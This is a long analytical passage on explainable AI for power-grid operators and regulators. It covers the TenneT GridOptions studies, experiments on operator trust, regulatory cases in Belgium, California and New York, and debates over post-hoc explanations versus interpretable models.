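An ordinary advice tool recommends one action, which the operator can accept or reject, and its explanation gives only reasons to accept. GridOptions instead presents evidence for and against several options, following an idea that Miller called "evaluative AI" in 2023.

An operator who uses GridOptions to look for congestion in the next 24 hours first sees an hour-by-hour table of what would happen under the default plan. The operator picks out the congested hours and opens a second table that lists the overloaded lines and transformers. Next, the operator adds the tool's alternative strategies to the first table, compares them, and checks the flows that the most promising one would cause. Finally, the operator looks at a drawing of the substation that shows the exact switching actions. Operators sometimes skipped the drawing because they already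 knew which switches to move.

Suppose the default plan would load a line to 115% of its limit tomorrow afternoon. One strategy moves a single switch and reduces the load to 98%. Another takes three switching actions and reduces it to 85%, but raises the load on a neighbouring line to 94%. If a tool recommended the second strategy, the 85% figure could be given as a truthful justification. An operator who sees both strategies also sees the 94% and the extra switching, and may know that a crew is working near one of the switches.

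The search method supports this, because it looks for several good strategies that differ from one another instead of a single best one. We can learn little about SHAP or LIME from the TenneT scores, because the tool's evidence consists of calculated power flows. The operators compared line loadings, which they do every day, and did not have to interpret feature attributions.

Viebahn and colleagues expect that giving operators a set of options will reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. This is plausible because people who compare options have to look at some of the disadvantages. But Viebahn and colleagues did not test this, and operators could get into the habit of choosing whichever option is at the top of the table. A proper test would give some operators a single recommendation with reasons and others a set of options, and would include bad advice in both.

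### How operators find out why something happened

For a master's thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) watched eight operators of different ranks in a regional TenneT control room over two half-shifts and talked to four of them between tasks. Koster found that the forecasts came only every one to three hours and did not indicate why a problem would occur. The operators worked out the reasons themselves from the weather, the maintenance schedule and market prices. They also did this to satisfy themselves that their own decision was sound, because they would be responsible for it.

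One incident shows what kind of explanation operators needed. A line's loading rose to 110%, although the forecast had shown no congestion. According to Koster, operators may tolerate 100–120% for a while, because these percentages allow for the loss of another element and the line is using only 50–60% of its physical capacity. When the loading reached 120%, the senior operator tested two switching options in the control-room software, but neither was enough. Redispatch, which means paying power stations to change their output, would have taken too long. The operator therefore isolated part of the grid, which relieved the line but left that part unable to survive another loss. The operator then arranged 50 MW of redispatch with two producers as a lasting solution.

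The operator found the cause only then: a plant that had declared zero output was producing 70 MW. An explanation of the forecast might have listed the declared zero among its inputs, but the operator would still have needed the live measurement to see that the declaration was false. Koster suggests software that continually compares forecasts with measurements, which would probably have helped the operator find the plant sooner than any explanation of how the forecast worked. GridOptions takes its data from the same forecasting software. If it had offered five strategies that evening, the evidence for and against all five would have contained the same 70 MW error.

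Koster also noticed that operators narrowed their attention during an emergency. Sometimes they watched only the bar charts of line loadings, and more information hindered them. They looked for causes later, when the grid was under control. An explanation of a model's output may therefore be more useful before or after an emergency than during one. These are one observer's notes from about eight hours in one control room, without recordings, but they are consistent with the accounts of North American control rooms, where operators also rely on physical information and their own checks.

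### Letting operators steer the tool

The same observations led to a design study. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, point out that information in GridOptions flows only one way. The tool presents strategies, but operators can't ask it to try their own ideas. The researchers propose an interface in which operators and the tool work out plans together, in a different way for each timescale.

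In real time, after an unexpected outage, the operator would tell the tool to search only one region and finish in under five minutes. Hours ahead, the operator could fix the layout of one substation, ask for the best change at a second, and build a plan in steps, carrying out only as many as the situation requires. A day ahead, when weather forecasts still disagree, the operator could ask whether the plan for one forecast would also work under another.

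An operator who wonders why the tool passed over a familiar switching action could require that action, run the search again and see which line overloads. This would be a kind of counterfactual explanation, calculated from the grid's equations, and could answer some "why not" questions better than a chart. The proposed screen also keeps adopted plans on a timeline and updates their expected effect with every new forecast. Operators could then learn what kinds of plan tend to fail, which they need to know to rely on the tool appropriately.

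This is still a proposal. Operators did not have time to try it, so Koster showed mock-ups to two TenneT experts (a control-room researcher and the lead engineer of the optimisation tool) in two hour-long sessions. Both liked the timeline, which the engineer compared to scrolling through a rain radar. The engineer was less sure that operators should steer the search, because a properly constrained optimiser should ideally do the job by itself. The undeclared 70 MW is a good argument for letting operators steer, since an operator who knew about the plant could correct the tool, which could not have obtained that information by itself.

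### The AI4REALNET trials

Both TenneT papers belong to AI4REALNET, a research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control that runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million. The project's official summary for the year to September 2025, *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, is on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. It describes 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios and procedures for measuring operators' trust and workload, but gives no results from trials with operators. Among the publications listed on the project's CORDIS page, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, only the GridOptions evaluation has a title that mentions a test with users of a grid tool.

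More studies may follow. *AINETUS*, a presentation of the project's software by its coordinator, Bessa, describes a plan to bring the components together at the French system operator RTE in April 2026, and names testing with people as one of the aims. The software includes an "explainability dashboard" and a separate function that predicts when the AI assistant is about to fail. A trial could give one group of operators only the dashboard and another only the failure warnings. If the group with the warnings caught more bad advice, a utility would know to buy the warning function first.

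Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who wrote the project's framework, want companies to introduce such tools in steps, so operators have time to learn what a tool can do. They also say the project still needs measures of uncertainty and reliability, to assess the models and to give people sound reasons to trust them.

### Advice in a simulated chemical plant

Researchers have run controlled experiments in simulated control rooms from other industries. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), 47 people ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three kinds of equipment failure. Everyone had the written procedures on screen. About half also had a panel that named the probable root cause, sometimes before the first alarm, and listed the steps to take.

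Part of the panel's advice came from a black box, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning that calculated the exact setting for a valve or pump. A simpler probabilistic model, built from expert knowledge, gave a range of acceptable settings. If the network's setting fell outside that range, participants saw only the range. A grid company could copy this safeguard, which works even if nobody can explain the network.

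People with the AI panel reacted sooner, recovered faster, followed the procedures more accurately, had fewer alarms and found the work less demanding than people without it. But the plants ended up in much the same condition in both groups, and the measure of overall performance was higher without the AI. That result is hard to interpret because the paper defines overall performance by recovery time in one place and by how correctly people stabilised the plant in another. When many alarms came in, people with the panel had trouble both following its exact settings and saving the plant.

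The paper's abstract reports that the system increased situational awareness, or people's grasp of what was happening in the plant, but the results section reports lower awareness in the group with AI. The lower awareness fits the eye-tracking data, which show that people with the AI panel looked mainly at its suggestions and less at the procedures. An operator who works this way may do well until the suggestions stop making sense.

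Participants who found the suggestions more explainable tended to have better situational awareness. This could mean that explanations help, or that people who understood the plant well found the suggestions easier to follow. The experiment can't separate the two, because everyone in the AI group got the cause and the advice together. Abbas and colleagues also treated the network's settings as ideal and counted departures from them as errors. As at TenneT, participants were not tested on whether they could spot bad advice from the tool.

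Support systems can improve decisions in some settings. Abbas and colleagues cite an experiment in which 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new nuclear-plant operators made 25% fewer errors when a program helped them identify the right emergency procedure. But this result reflects the program's help as a whole, and explanations are only one kind of help such a program might offer.

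### When the explanation includes the answer

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) included wrong advice in their study, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*. Their 30 online participants judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. They earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones. Some plans came from a conventional planning program, which was always right. The others came from a language model, and the researchers made sure that half of these were wrong.

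Each participant judged two plans under each of four conditions. The table shows three of the conditions, with trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Source of the plans | Correct judgements, out of 2 | Trust after learning the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | 1.76 | 6.27 |
| Language model | 1.52 | 3.85 |
| Language model, with a chance to revise the plan | 1.38 | 4.45 |

In the fourth condition, participants also read an explanation of the language model's plan. Their judgements improved to 1.76 out of 2, but their trust did not differ significantly from trust in the same model without explanations. Chen and colleagues conclude that people's trust in a planner depends mainly on whether its plans are correct.

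The improvement in judgement is much weaker evidence than it appears. A typical explanation was that the plan was wrong because the robot had failed to move ball 4 to room 1. Participants read this before they accepted or rejected the plan, whereas those judging unexplained plans had to decide before they learned whether the plan was correct. The explained condition therefore tested whether people would repeat an answer already on the screen, and about one judgement in eight still contradicted it. The problem also affects the revision condition, but differently, because participants there judged a new plan that was not guaranteed to be correct.

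The result on trust is more informative, though easy to misread. Since half of the language model's plans were wrong, more trust overall would not have been an improvement. Ideally, people would trust the model more on good plans and less on bad ones, which could leave the average unchanged. Chen and colleagues mention this possibility, but an average trust score can't confirm it. The small, statistically uncertain rise in trust after revisions is more worrying, because the model was no better at planning than before and the participants' judgements were, if anything, slightly worse.

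The explanations were also unlike SHAP values. The researchers wrote them by checking each plan against the rules of the task, so they resemble a contingency analysis that reports which line a switching plan would overload. A planner at a system operator can already get that information. The study did not test explanations of how the language model arrived at its plan.

### Ships, parole and security alerts

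Officers who supervise an automatic ship have a task similar to that of control-room operators, because in both cases the system proposes an action and a person has to decide in time whether it is safe. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) tested explanations that compare the system's proposed manoeuvre with the original route or with an alternative. Participants liked the explanations and felt they understood the system better, but reported more workload. One participant thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. The researchers warn that some of the enthusiasm may be due to novelty, which wears off. Novelty may also have influenced the operators at TenneT, who were judging a fairly new tool.

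*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that fairness explanations improved people's decisions in an experiment on parole. The researchers made up both the AI's recommendations and the explanations so that they could control how strongly each one was biased and in which direction. They could not run post-hoc methods on COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts reoffending, and they accept that their findings may not carry over to real AI. For a grid, a rough equivalent of a fairness explanation would be a notice that the classifier tends to underestimate the danger when several lines are out of service. That information comes from testing the model on many cases, and an attribution for a single output wouldn't contain it.

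*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compared four styles of explanation for analysts who separate real cyberattacks from false alarms, and counted how often analysts changed their initial judgement after reading an explanation. This is better than asking people whether an explanation influenced them, provided the researchers also check whether the changes were from wrong to right. The study also measures "trust calibration" with a questionnaire about trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is, so a trust score can show calibration only if it is compared with the system's accuracy.

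Furby et al. (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tried to separate the effect of a model's advice from the effect of its explanation. Experts diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, and laypeople played blackjack. In both tasks, a model suggested an answer and listed the recognisable features it had detected. Participants could report that the suggestion had influenced them, that the features had, or that neither had. People sometimes misjudge what influenced them, so a second group that saw only the suggestion would be a useful check.

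The laboratory setting may also affect how much people rely on a tool. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) cites a 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues on whether the design of such studies causes over-reliance. A participant who judges robot plans at home for a small bonus has less reason to check an answer than an operator whose mistake could black out a city, and less knowledge to check it with.

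### What people would do with an explanation

For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer-science teachers about imaginary AI systems that recommended drug doses or placed students in courses. They identified 60 actions that people might take in response and 12 kinds of information that would support those actions. Many of the actions would take place away from the screen, such as phoning a pharmacist or talking to a colleague.

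One doctor wanted to know which variables the model had used. When interviewers asked what the doctor would do with that information, the doctor thought about it and could say only that it would increase trust in the application. A company could ask its control-room staff what they would do with an explanation before it pays for a screen to display one. Good answers might include running a simulation, calling an engineer or checking a particular sensor. The company could then test whether the screen leads staff to take those actions in the right cases.

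The doctors and teachers also did not distinguish between the algorithm, its explanations and the rest of the interface. If TenneT's operators think the same way, their usability score of 91.7 reflects the tables, the drawings and the quality of the strategies together. Finding out what the evidence for and against each option contributes to the score would require removing that evidence for some of the operators.

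### Testing forecasters and regulators

Forecasters would be easier to test than control-room operators because they can adjust a model's demand forecast by hand, and meter readings soon show whether the adjustment helped. A researcher could give half of them an attribution for each forecast, include some days on which the model had received the wrong temperature, and count how often each group adjusted the forecast in the right direction. Traders would need a longer trial because a single day's profit depends heavily on luck.

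The first difficulty in studying regulators is defining a good decision. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a regulator's role in their framework but do not test it with a regulator. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) tests AI agents using a regulated assessment framework. The test covers the agents' performance, which an assessor might judge soundly without any explanation of how the agents work.

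Researchers could test how explanations affect regulators by giving them case files on simulated incidents, where the researchers know whether the company took reasonable care. Some files would include an explanation of the model's output, and the researchers would count wrong verdicts with and without it. They should look especially for errors in the company's favour, because an attribution that lists high load, low wind and a line outage makes a model's mistake look understandable. A regulator who reads it might pay less attention to whether anyone had tested the model with that line out of service, when nobody had.

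## What regulatory cases show and how explanations fare in disputes

Regulators in Belgium, California and New York have dealt with machine-learning models at companies they supervise. They mostly asked how a model works in general, what data it uses, who has reviewed it and what the company does with its output. An explanation of a single output matters more after something has gone wrong, when the company that provides the explanation may also have to pay for the damage.

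### Belgium: approving a method in advance

Elia, the Belgian system operator, pays power stations and other suppliers to stand ready in case generation and demand differ. Holding too little reserve could endanger the grid if wind power drops unexpectedly, while holding too much makes customers pay for idle capacity. In a study of how it buys reserves, Elia (2022) describes calculating the amount it needs each day from the risks it expects on the system. It aims to keep this amount as low as possible while wind and solar power grow. De Vos, Stevens and colleagues at Elia, the company N-SIDE and the Université catholique de Louvain had already published a proof of concept that used machine learning for this calculation, *Dynamic dimensioning approach for operating reserves*. Because the article appeared in an academic journal, outsiders could examine the idea.

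The EU's 2017 regulation on grid operation requires Elia to submit such a method to the Belgian energy regulator, CREG, for approval (Elia, 2024). The method is part of a longer agreement on how Elia keeps its area in balance. CREG approved the first version of that agreement on 27 May 2019, according to an amendment request by Elia (2021). Elia (2024) presented a later version, again after CREG's approval. An annex to Elia's explanatory note (2023) describes the machine-learning algorithms, one of which is k-means.

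K-means sorts past cases into groups with similar conditions. If it puts tomorrow evening in a group of windy winter evenings, an engineer can list the other evenings in the group and see how far generation and demand differed on each. That list explains tomorrow's figure fairly well without SHAP values. A deep neural network provides no such list, so the Belgian case is weak evidence of how a regulator would treat one.

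CREG approves the method before Elia calculates any particular day's reserve, so the approval can't depend on an explanation of that day's figure. A single day would also be a poor test of the method. The EU regulation requires the reserve to cover imbalances at least 99% of the time, so the reserve for shortages could be too small in about 350 of the year's 35,040 quarter-hours without breaking the rule. If it is too small one evening, the cause may be a model error or the shortfall may be one the rule allows, and only a comparison over many months can separate the two.

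In a report on a public consultation, Elia (2023) describes a planned yearly check. Elia will calculate the previous year's reserve needs with the approved method and compare them with the resources that were available. This would detect missing reserves, but not a model that underestimated the needs, because the check takes the calculated needs as given. Detecting such a model requires comparing the calculated needs with the imbalances that actually occurred.

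According to the same report, Elia intends to exclude exceptional events from the yearly check, such as days when Europe's linked power markets fail to trade together. It is much more reluctant to remove periods from the training data, because the algorithms need a large dataset. Both choices affect how good the method looks, and a regulator can question them without knowing anything about feature attribution.

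### California: reviewing models of wildfire risk

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies much of northern and central California, where its equipment has started several destructive wildfires. Its risk model predicts which places need attention first. In the documentation of the model's fourth version, PG&E defines wildfire risk as a combination of two predictions: how likely an ignition is at a given place during one fire season, and how serious the consequences would be. The models behind these predictions are trained on past events, equipment data and weather records, and PG&E uses the results in its wildfire mitigation plan and work schedules. According to PG&E's overview of the methods, its analysts try several machine-learning algorithms for each kind of event and choose the most suitable one.

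The consultancy E3 (2022) reviewed four sub-models of the 2021 version, including those for ignitions after a wire fails, ignitions when vegetation touches the equipment and the consequences of a fire. The reviewers attached their CVs and described their experience in distribution planning, risk modelling and machine learning, as well as their extensive work on PG&E's system. That familiarity helps a reviewer notice an implausible result, but it also gives a regulator reason to ask how independent the reviewer is.

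Dividing the model in this way makes its output easier to use. Suppose two lines have the same risk score, one because its wires are old and the other because a fire there would spread quickly towards a town. PG&E might replace the wires on the first line and bury the second. A planner can see the difference by looking at the sub-models' outputs separately, even if each sub-model is a black box.

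San Diego Gas & Electric also commissioned outside reviews of its planning model, WiNGS-Planning. PA, a consultancy, compared how the company had started, developed and operated the model with industry best practice for machine learning. It found the team competent and reported that the company had followed, or was still following, earlier reviewers' recommendations. Such a review can find missing tests or careless handling of data. But a model built to best practice can still predict badly in rare winds, because its data include few of them.

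Rare winds became a public concern after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, when high winds and dry air followed several wet years that had left a lot of vegetation to burn. California's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety asked the Wildfire Safety Advisory Board whether the utilities' models represent such extremes adequately. The staff draft of the board's *Consideration of Extremes in Utility Risk Models* (2026) treats how the models' results are used as a key part of the answer.

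A model might underestimate fire damage by half on every power line. It would still rank the lines correctly, so crews would start in the right places. But a planner who used the same figures to decide whether burying a line was worth the cost would undervalue the work. A SHAP chart for one line would not expose the error, since it only divides the model's score among its inputs.

Regulators could also check whether there are fewer fires. Staff of the Wildfire Safety Advisory Board (2025) analysed the state's records of fires caused by power equipment and the ignitions that utilities had reported. They found no strong trend in either, although ignitions had fallen in areas with a high fire threat. They also named limited data as a key obstacle to independent analysis. Even a clear fall would not prove that the risk models had identified the right lines for crews to work on, because the weather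 changes from year to year and utilities take other precautions, such as preventive power shut-offs and more sensitive settings on protective devices. Staff at the state's utility commission, the CPUC, evaluated the wildfire risk in PG&E's 2024 filing together with these two precautions.

PG&E's *Kincade and Dixie AB 1054 Wildfire Cost Review and Recovery Proceeding* concerns who pays the costs of two fires. The company's testimony includes a chapter on each fire and another, with eight witnesses, on the prudence of its operations. If a risk model had ranked a line low and a fire then started there, a utility would have to defend its reliance on that ranking in similar testimony. It would need witnesses who knew how staff had used the model and what else staff had known about the line. Those witnesses could use a chart of the model's inputs to support their testimony, but the chart would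 hardly be enough on its own.

### New York: starting with an inventory

New York's regulator started by asking where utilities use AI. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, on 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. They must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and state whether they use classical machine learning or generative AI.

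That distinction will help the commission find tools that might generate made-up facts, which is one of its concerns, but it won't identify black boxes, because a short decision tree and a deep neural network both count as classical machine learning. The order defines an AI system even more broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which could include a conventional program that schedules power stations.

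The commission lists "transparency issues" among seven weaknesses of AI systems, which also include bias, configuration errors and cyberattacks. Explaining individual outputs would address only part of that list. Utilities also use AI for very different tasks. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses it in customer service and to look for equipment problems before they affect anyone, while the New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone data on vegetation. People therefore need different things when the AI is wrong, such as the right answer for a customer asking about a bill or the photograph for a crew falsely warned about a tree.

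The first inventories were due in mid-November, so the New York case is evidence of what a regulator asks for first, but not yet of what it accepts. Asking for an inventory first is still sensible, because a commission can't request an explanation of a model it doesn't know a utility uses, and a small commission may have to choose which ten of a hundred tools to study closely.

### A forecast that was too low

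In its 2024 white paper, NERC raises the case of an AI demand forecast that is too low, so the company commits too little generation (too few power stations are ready to run). Suppose this happens on a January evening. At noon the day before, a neural network forecasts demand of 20,000 MW for 18:00, and planners commit stations that can supply 6% more, or 21,200 MW. Demand reaches 22,000 MW, and the system operator has to cut off customers. Those customers claim compensation, and the regulator asks whether the operator acted prudently.

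An expert computes a SHAP attribution for the forecast, which was 1,000 MW above the average for January evenings. The attribution assigns 600 MW of this difference to the previous day's demand, 300 MW to the day of the week and 100 MW to the temperature. This explains why the forecast was above the average, but does not directly explain the 2,000 MW that the model missed. However, 100 MW is a small contribution for such a bitterly cold evening, so the expert should check which temperature the model received.

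The log shows that the model used a temperature of 1 °C from a weather forecast issued at midnight. A newer forecast of −7 °C, which proved correct, had arrived at 9:00, but the software had failed to load it. This looks like the cause of the shortage, but the log alone can't establish that, because the model might have given much the same forecast with the right temperature.

To find out, the expert can rerun the stored model with −7 °C and leave the other inputs unchanged. The table shows two possible results, assuming the planners would have kept their 6% margin.

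| Temperature given to the model | Forecast | Generation committed | Compared with demand of 22,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C, as on the day | 20,000 MW | 21,200 MW | 800 MW too little |
| −7 °C, if the model responds strongly to cold | 21,600 MW | 22,896 MW | 896 MW to spare |
| −7 °C, if the model responds weakly to cold | 20,300 MW | 21,518 MW | 482 MW too little |

In the second row, the failed update caused the shortage. In the third, the correct temperature would have reduced the shortage but not prevented it, so the model was also at fault. Lawyers would recognise this as a "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the error. The test is a counterfactual, but counterfactual methods look for the smallest change that would produce the necessary forecast, here about 20,755 MW. Such a method might report that the previous day's demand would have had to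 be 900 MW higher. Even if that were true of the model, it would be useless in the dispute, because the previous day's figure was correct. The expert has to replace the wrong value with the right one, and needs the log to know which value was wrong.

Even the second row doesn't fully establish the cause. The extra power stations might have failed to start in the cold, or the lines might have lacked the capacity to carry their power to customers. The regulator would need outage records and a new run of the scheduling program to rule out these possibilities.

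Foreseeability depends mostly on how the model performed on earlier days. Tongxin Zheng of ISO New England, which runs the grid in six American states, calls load forecasting the most successful use of AI in grid operations. The company has used neural networks to forecast load for over 20 years. According to Zheng, its target error for short-term forecasts has been 1.8% from October to May and 2.6% from June to August. The error in the January example is 9.1% of demand, about five times the target for that month. But if such a target refers to an average, a company can meet it and still make a dangerously large error one evening. For example, a model that is wrong by 1.5% on 29 days and by 10.5% on the thirtieth has an average error of 1.8%.

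The customers' lawyers should therefore ask how large the errors were on the coldest days of earlier winters. If they were often around 8% and the planners still kept a margin of 6%, the company could have foreseen the shortage. Attributions for many earlier evenings might help show this, though one for the disputed evening would not. If the temperature's contribution stayed small whenever it was very cold, an engineer reviewing them could have noticed that the model responded too weakly to cold. A plain chart of errors against temperature would have revealed the same problem with less work, though not its source.

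To judge prudence, the regulator has to know what the planners saw at noon and what they could reasonably have done. The log might show that the temperature on their screen was already twelve hours old and that nobody had set up a warning for a failed update. If the screen had also displayed the attribution, that could count against the company, because the planners would have had a clue that the model's forecast was based on a fairly mild evening. A company's lawyers might therefore advise against showing explanations to staff, even if the explanations would sometimes prevent a mistake.

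### When the company chooses the explanation

In the January dispute, the company's expert would probably prepare the attribution and could choose what to compare the forecast with. The temperature of 1 °C added 100 MW compared with other January evenings, but might add 900 MW compared with evenings from the whole year. Both figures would be true, and the company could present the larger one as proof that its model took the cold into account.

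*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this freedom makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable when the people giving and receiving them have opposed interests. Its example is a bank that refuses a loan to a customer who suspects discrimination. The paper does not object to engineers using such explanations to debug their own model, because everyone involved then wants the most informative explanation.

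Bordt and colleagues argue that a customer who wants to contest a bank's decision, or to do better next time, needs a true explanation, but that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for an output. There are many plausible ways to describe how the model behaves near one case, and no objective standard for choosing among them. The bank can therefore choose a description that makes its decision hard to challenge, and an outsider can't prove that it chose wrongly. It can do this without falsifying anything, by varying the explanation method, the method's settings, the reference data or the model itself.

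Bordt and colleagues demonstrate these choices on small public datasets. For one person in an income dataset, SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to age, while a counterfactual method ranked capital gains first. In a credit dataset with 20 inputs, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations, so a bank could choose which to give. The explanations also depended on the model. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of credit model worked for another, though the two were similarly accurate (76% and 74%).

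Their most worrying example used two classifiers, one trained on real breast-cancer diagnoses and the other on random labels. The first was right in 96% of test cases and the second in only 36%, but their SHAP charts were hard to tell apart. A judge who saw only the chart could not have known whether the model worked.

These examples don't establish how often explanations of grid models would conflict. They concern decisions about people, and several are charts of single cases, although an appendix adds cases that the researchers did not select by hand. The methods may also disagree because they answer different questions, an objection consistent with the findings of Shanklin and colleagues. Bordt and colleagues anticipate it and reply that this is their point, because the company decides which question to answer.

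### Fixing the method in advance

If the problem is the company's freedom to choose, a regulator could remove much of that freedom before any dispute arises. It could require a utility to register an explanation method, with its settings, reference data and software version, when a model enters service, and to deposit a copy of each version of the model with a third party. After an incident, an independent expert would compute the explanation. In the January case, the rule might require a comparison with the same hour and month in the previous three years, so the company could not switch to the whole year after seeing which figure looked better.

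Elia's reserve method already goes through a similar procedure. Elia proposes the method, other parties comment, CREG approves it, and Elia needs approval again to change it. An explanation method could go through the same steps. The regulator would also have to update the reference data from time to time, because winters from before a region's data centres opened would be a poor baseline for later ones.

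Bordt and colleagues don't think fixed methods are enough. Even with the same method and settings, the explanation depends on the exact shape of the model, and developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate. In one of their tests, two models trained on diabetes records agreed on 94% of cases but could have quite different SHAP charts for a patient to whom they gave the same answer. A utility that tries several algorithms, as PG&E's analysts do, could in principle favour the one with the most convenient explanations. People can also deliberately build models whose explanations are misleading. Bordt and colleagues accept that reviewing the source code could detect some of this, but see no clear way for an examiner to object to an ordinary choice between two good models.

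The strength of this objection depends on the dispute. The customers in the January case want to know what the model in service did that evening. Another model might have had a different explanation, but it wasn't in use, and the company chose its own model before it knew which evening would go to court. With the model, method and reference data all fixed, the company can manipulate little else. The objection is much stronger when a company can predict the accusation. A system operator that favoured its own affiliate's power stations would know that competitors might complain, and could choose a model whose explanations never drew attention to ownership.

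Utilities also deal with the same examiner for longer than the bank does. Bordt and colleagues write that an explanation can build trust only if the recipient can test it and the provider expects to remain in contact, because the provider then loses trust if caught giving a false one. A rejected applicant may never speak to the bank again, but a utility returns to the same commission for decades, and a misleading chart in one case could damage its credibility in the next. The utility therefore has a reason to be honest, if the commission has the staff and access to catch misleading explanations.

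If nobody has fixed a method in advance, a court could let each side's expert choose one. The choice would hardly matter if temperature came first under every reasonable comparison. If the ranking changed with each comparison, as it did for the classifier in the earlier example, the court would at least know not to rely on any one chart. Load had the largest share in one comparison of that classifier and none in another.

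### Testing the model instead

Bordt and colleagues would rather have the examiner test the model. They point out that an examiner must be able to run the model even to check that an explanation relates to it, and an examiner who can run the model can test it directly for the suspected problem without the company's explanation.

In the case of the affiliate, a regulator could take 1,000 past evenings with congestion and find pairs of power stations that would relieve the overload equally well at the same cost. It could then swap the two stations' owners in the data, rerun the congestion tool and count how often the choice changed. If the tool doesn't receive the owner as an input, the regulator could compare how often it picks the affiliate's station and how often it picks the other station in such pairs. A clear difference would be evidence of discrimination, and the company would have no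 say in how the regulator obtained it.

In what Bordt and colleagues call the minimalist scenario, an examiner submits cases and receives outputs without seeing the source code or the training data, so a vendor could agree to it and still keep its design secret. With full access, an examiner could also retrain the model with different settings or look for gaps in the data. Bordt and colleagues doubt that examiners would always have the people and money to do this for a system built by a large team. They also leave open how far an examiner could establish what the law requires just by running the model.

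Bordt and colleagues go a little too far when they call explanations useless once the examiner has this access. A security classifier may have 500 inputs, and a commission with two engineers can't test them all. An attribution can suggest where to start, as the small contribution of temperature did in the January case. Bordt and colleagues concede that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, but say what matters is that the examiner designs and runs them. A regulator that computed SHAP values with its own baseline would therefore avoid much of their criticism, though it would still have to justify the baseline to the company.

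Grid regulators can also check a model's output against metered or simulated results, whatever explanation the company gives. Meters record how much electricity people used on the evening of a bad forecast, and engineers can simulate a fault that a classifier labeled harmless. Someone examining a bank's credit model can't check its rejections this way, because the bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

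## Comparisons with interpretable models, formal verification and records

People can't follow a black-box model, which is the usual argument for post-hoc explanation, but a company has other ways to deal with this. It can use a model that people can read, prove that the black box stays within certain limits, simulate its advice before acting on it, or keep records that let others reconstruct what happened. Each of these answers some people's questions better than a SHAP chart does, but usually reduces accuracy, slows the work or takes more staff time.

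### Rudin's case for models people can read

Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that companies should use interpretable models from the start instead of attaching explanations to black boxes. An interpretable model has a restricted form. For example, it might use only a few inputs, or its output might be constrained to rise with load. The model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't differ from what the model computes.

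Rudin rejects as a myth the common objection that simple models are less accurate, at least for structured data (tables of quantities with a clear meaning). Part of the evidence comes from a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's power grid, using data that included free-text trouble tickets and cable records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about its origin, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models were sparse ones, which use few inputs. This is good evidence for slow work such as deciding which cables to inspect, but weaker evidence for predicting whether generators stay in step after a fault.

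Rudin also argues that explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the black box everywhere, the company could use the explanation instead. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are. The argument works well against surrogate trees, like the one that disagreed with a stability network in 24% of cases. It works less well against other methods, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. For example, "Restoring the line would lower the output from 0.80 to 0.45" was true of the classifier in the earlier examples, although it left out most of what the classifier does.

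Another argument for interpretable models is that they can use fewer inputs, which leaves less room for input errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors to predict reoffending. If people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all cases contain at least one error. Similarly, if each of 500 sensor measurements has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, about 39% of cases include a wrong one. For a rule that uses six measurements, the figure is only 0.6%. State estimation removes some bad readings, but an operator could check all six in person.

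Rudin reports that a model with three short rules, based on age and number of past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. But a company that charges for each prediction would lose its income if customers could do the calculation themselves. Vendors of grid software have a similar incentive to avoid simple models, so a utility could require them to show how much less accurate a simple model would be on the same test cases.

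### How decision trees and additive models work

To build a decision tree, a program looks for the question that best separates the safe cases from the unsafe ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 simulated cases are unsafe. The program can measure how mixed a group is by 2p(1 − p), where p is the unsafe share. For all 1,000 cases, this is 0.32. The question "Are imports above 900 MW?" splits them into 300 cases with high imports, of which 180 are unsafe, and 700 others, of which 20 are unsafe. The average of the measure across the two groups, weighted by group size, is 0.18. The program chooses the question that lowers this average the most and repeats the search within each group.

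The result is a set of security rules, such as "if imports exceed 900 MW and the northern line is out, the grid is unsafe". Control-room operators can use a rule like this directly, because they can see the imports on their screens and may be able to reduce them.

An additive model instead gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

risk = b + f₁(load) + f₂(wind) + f₃(outage)

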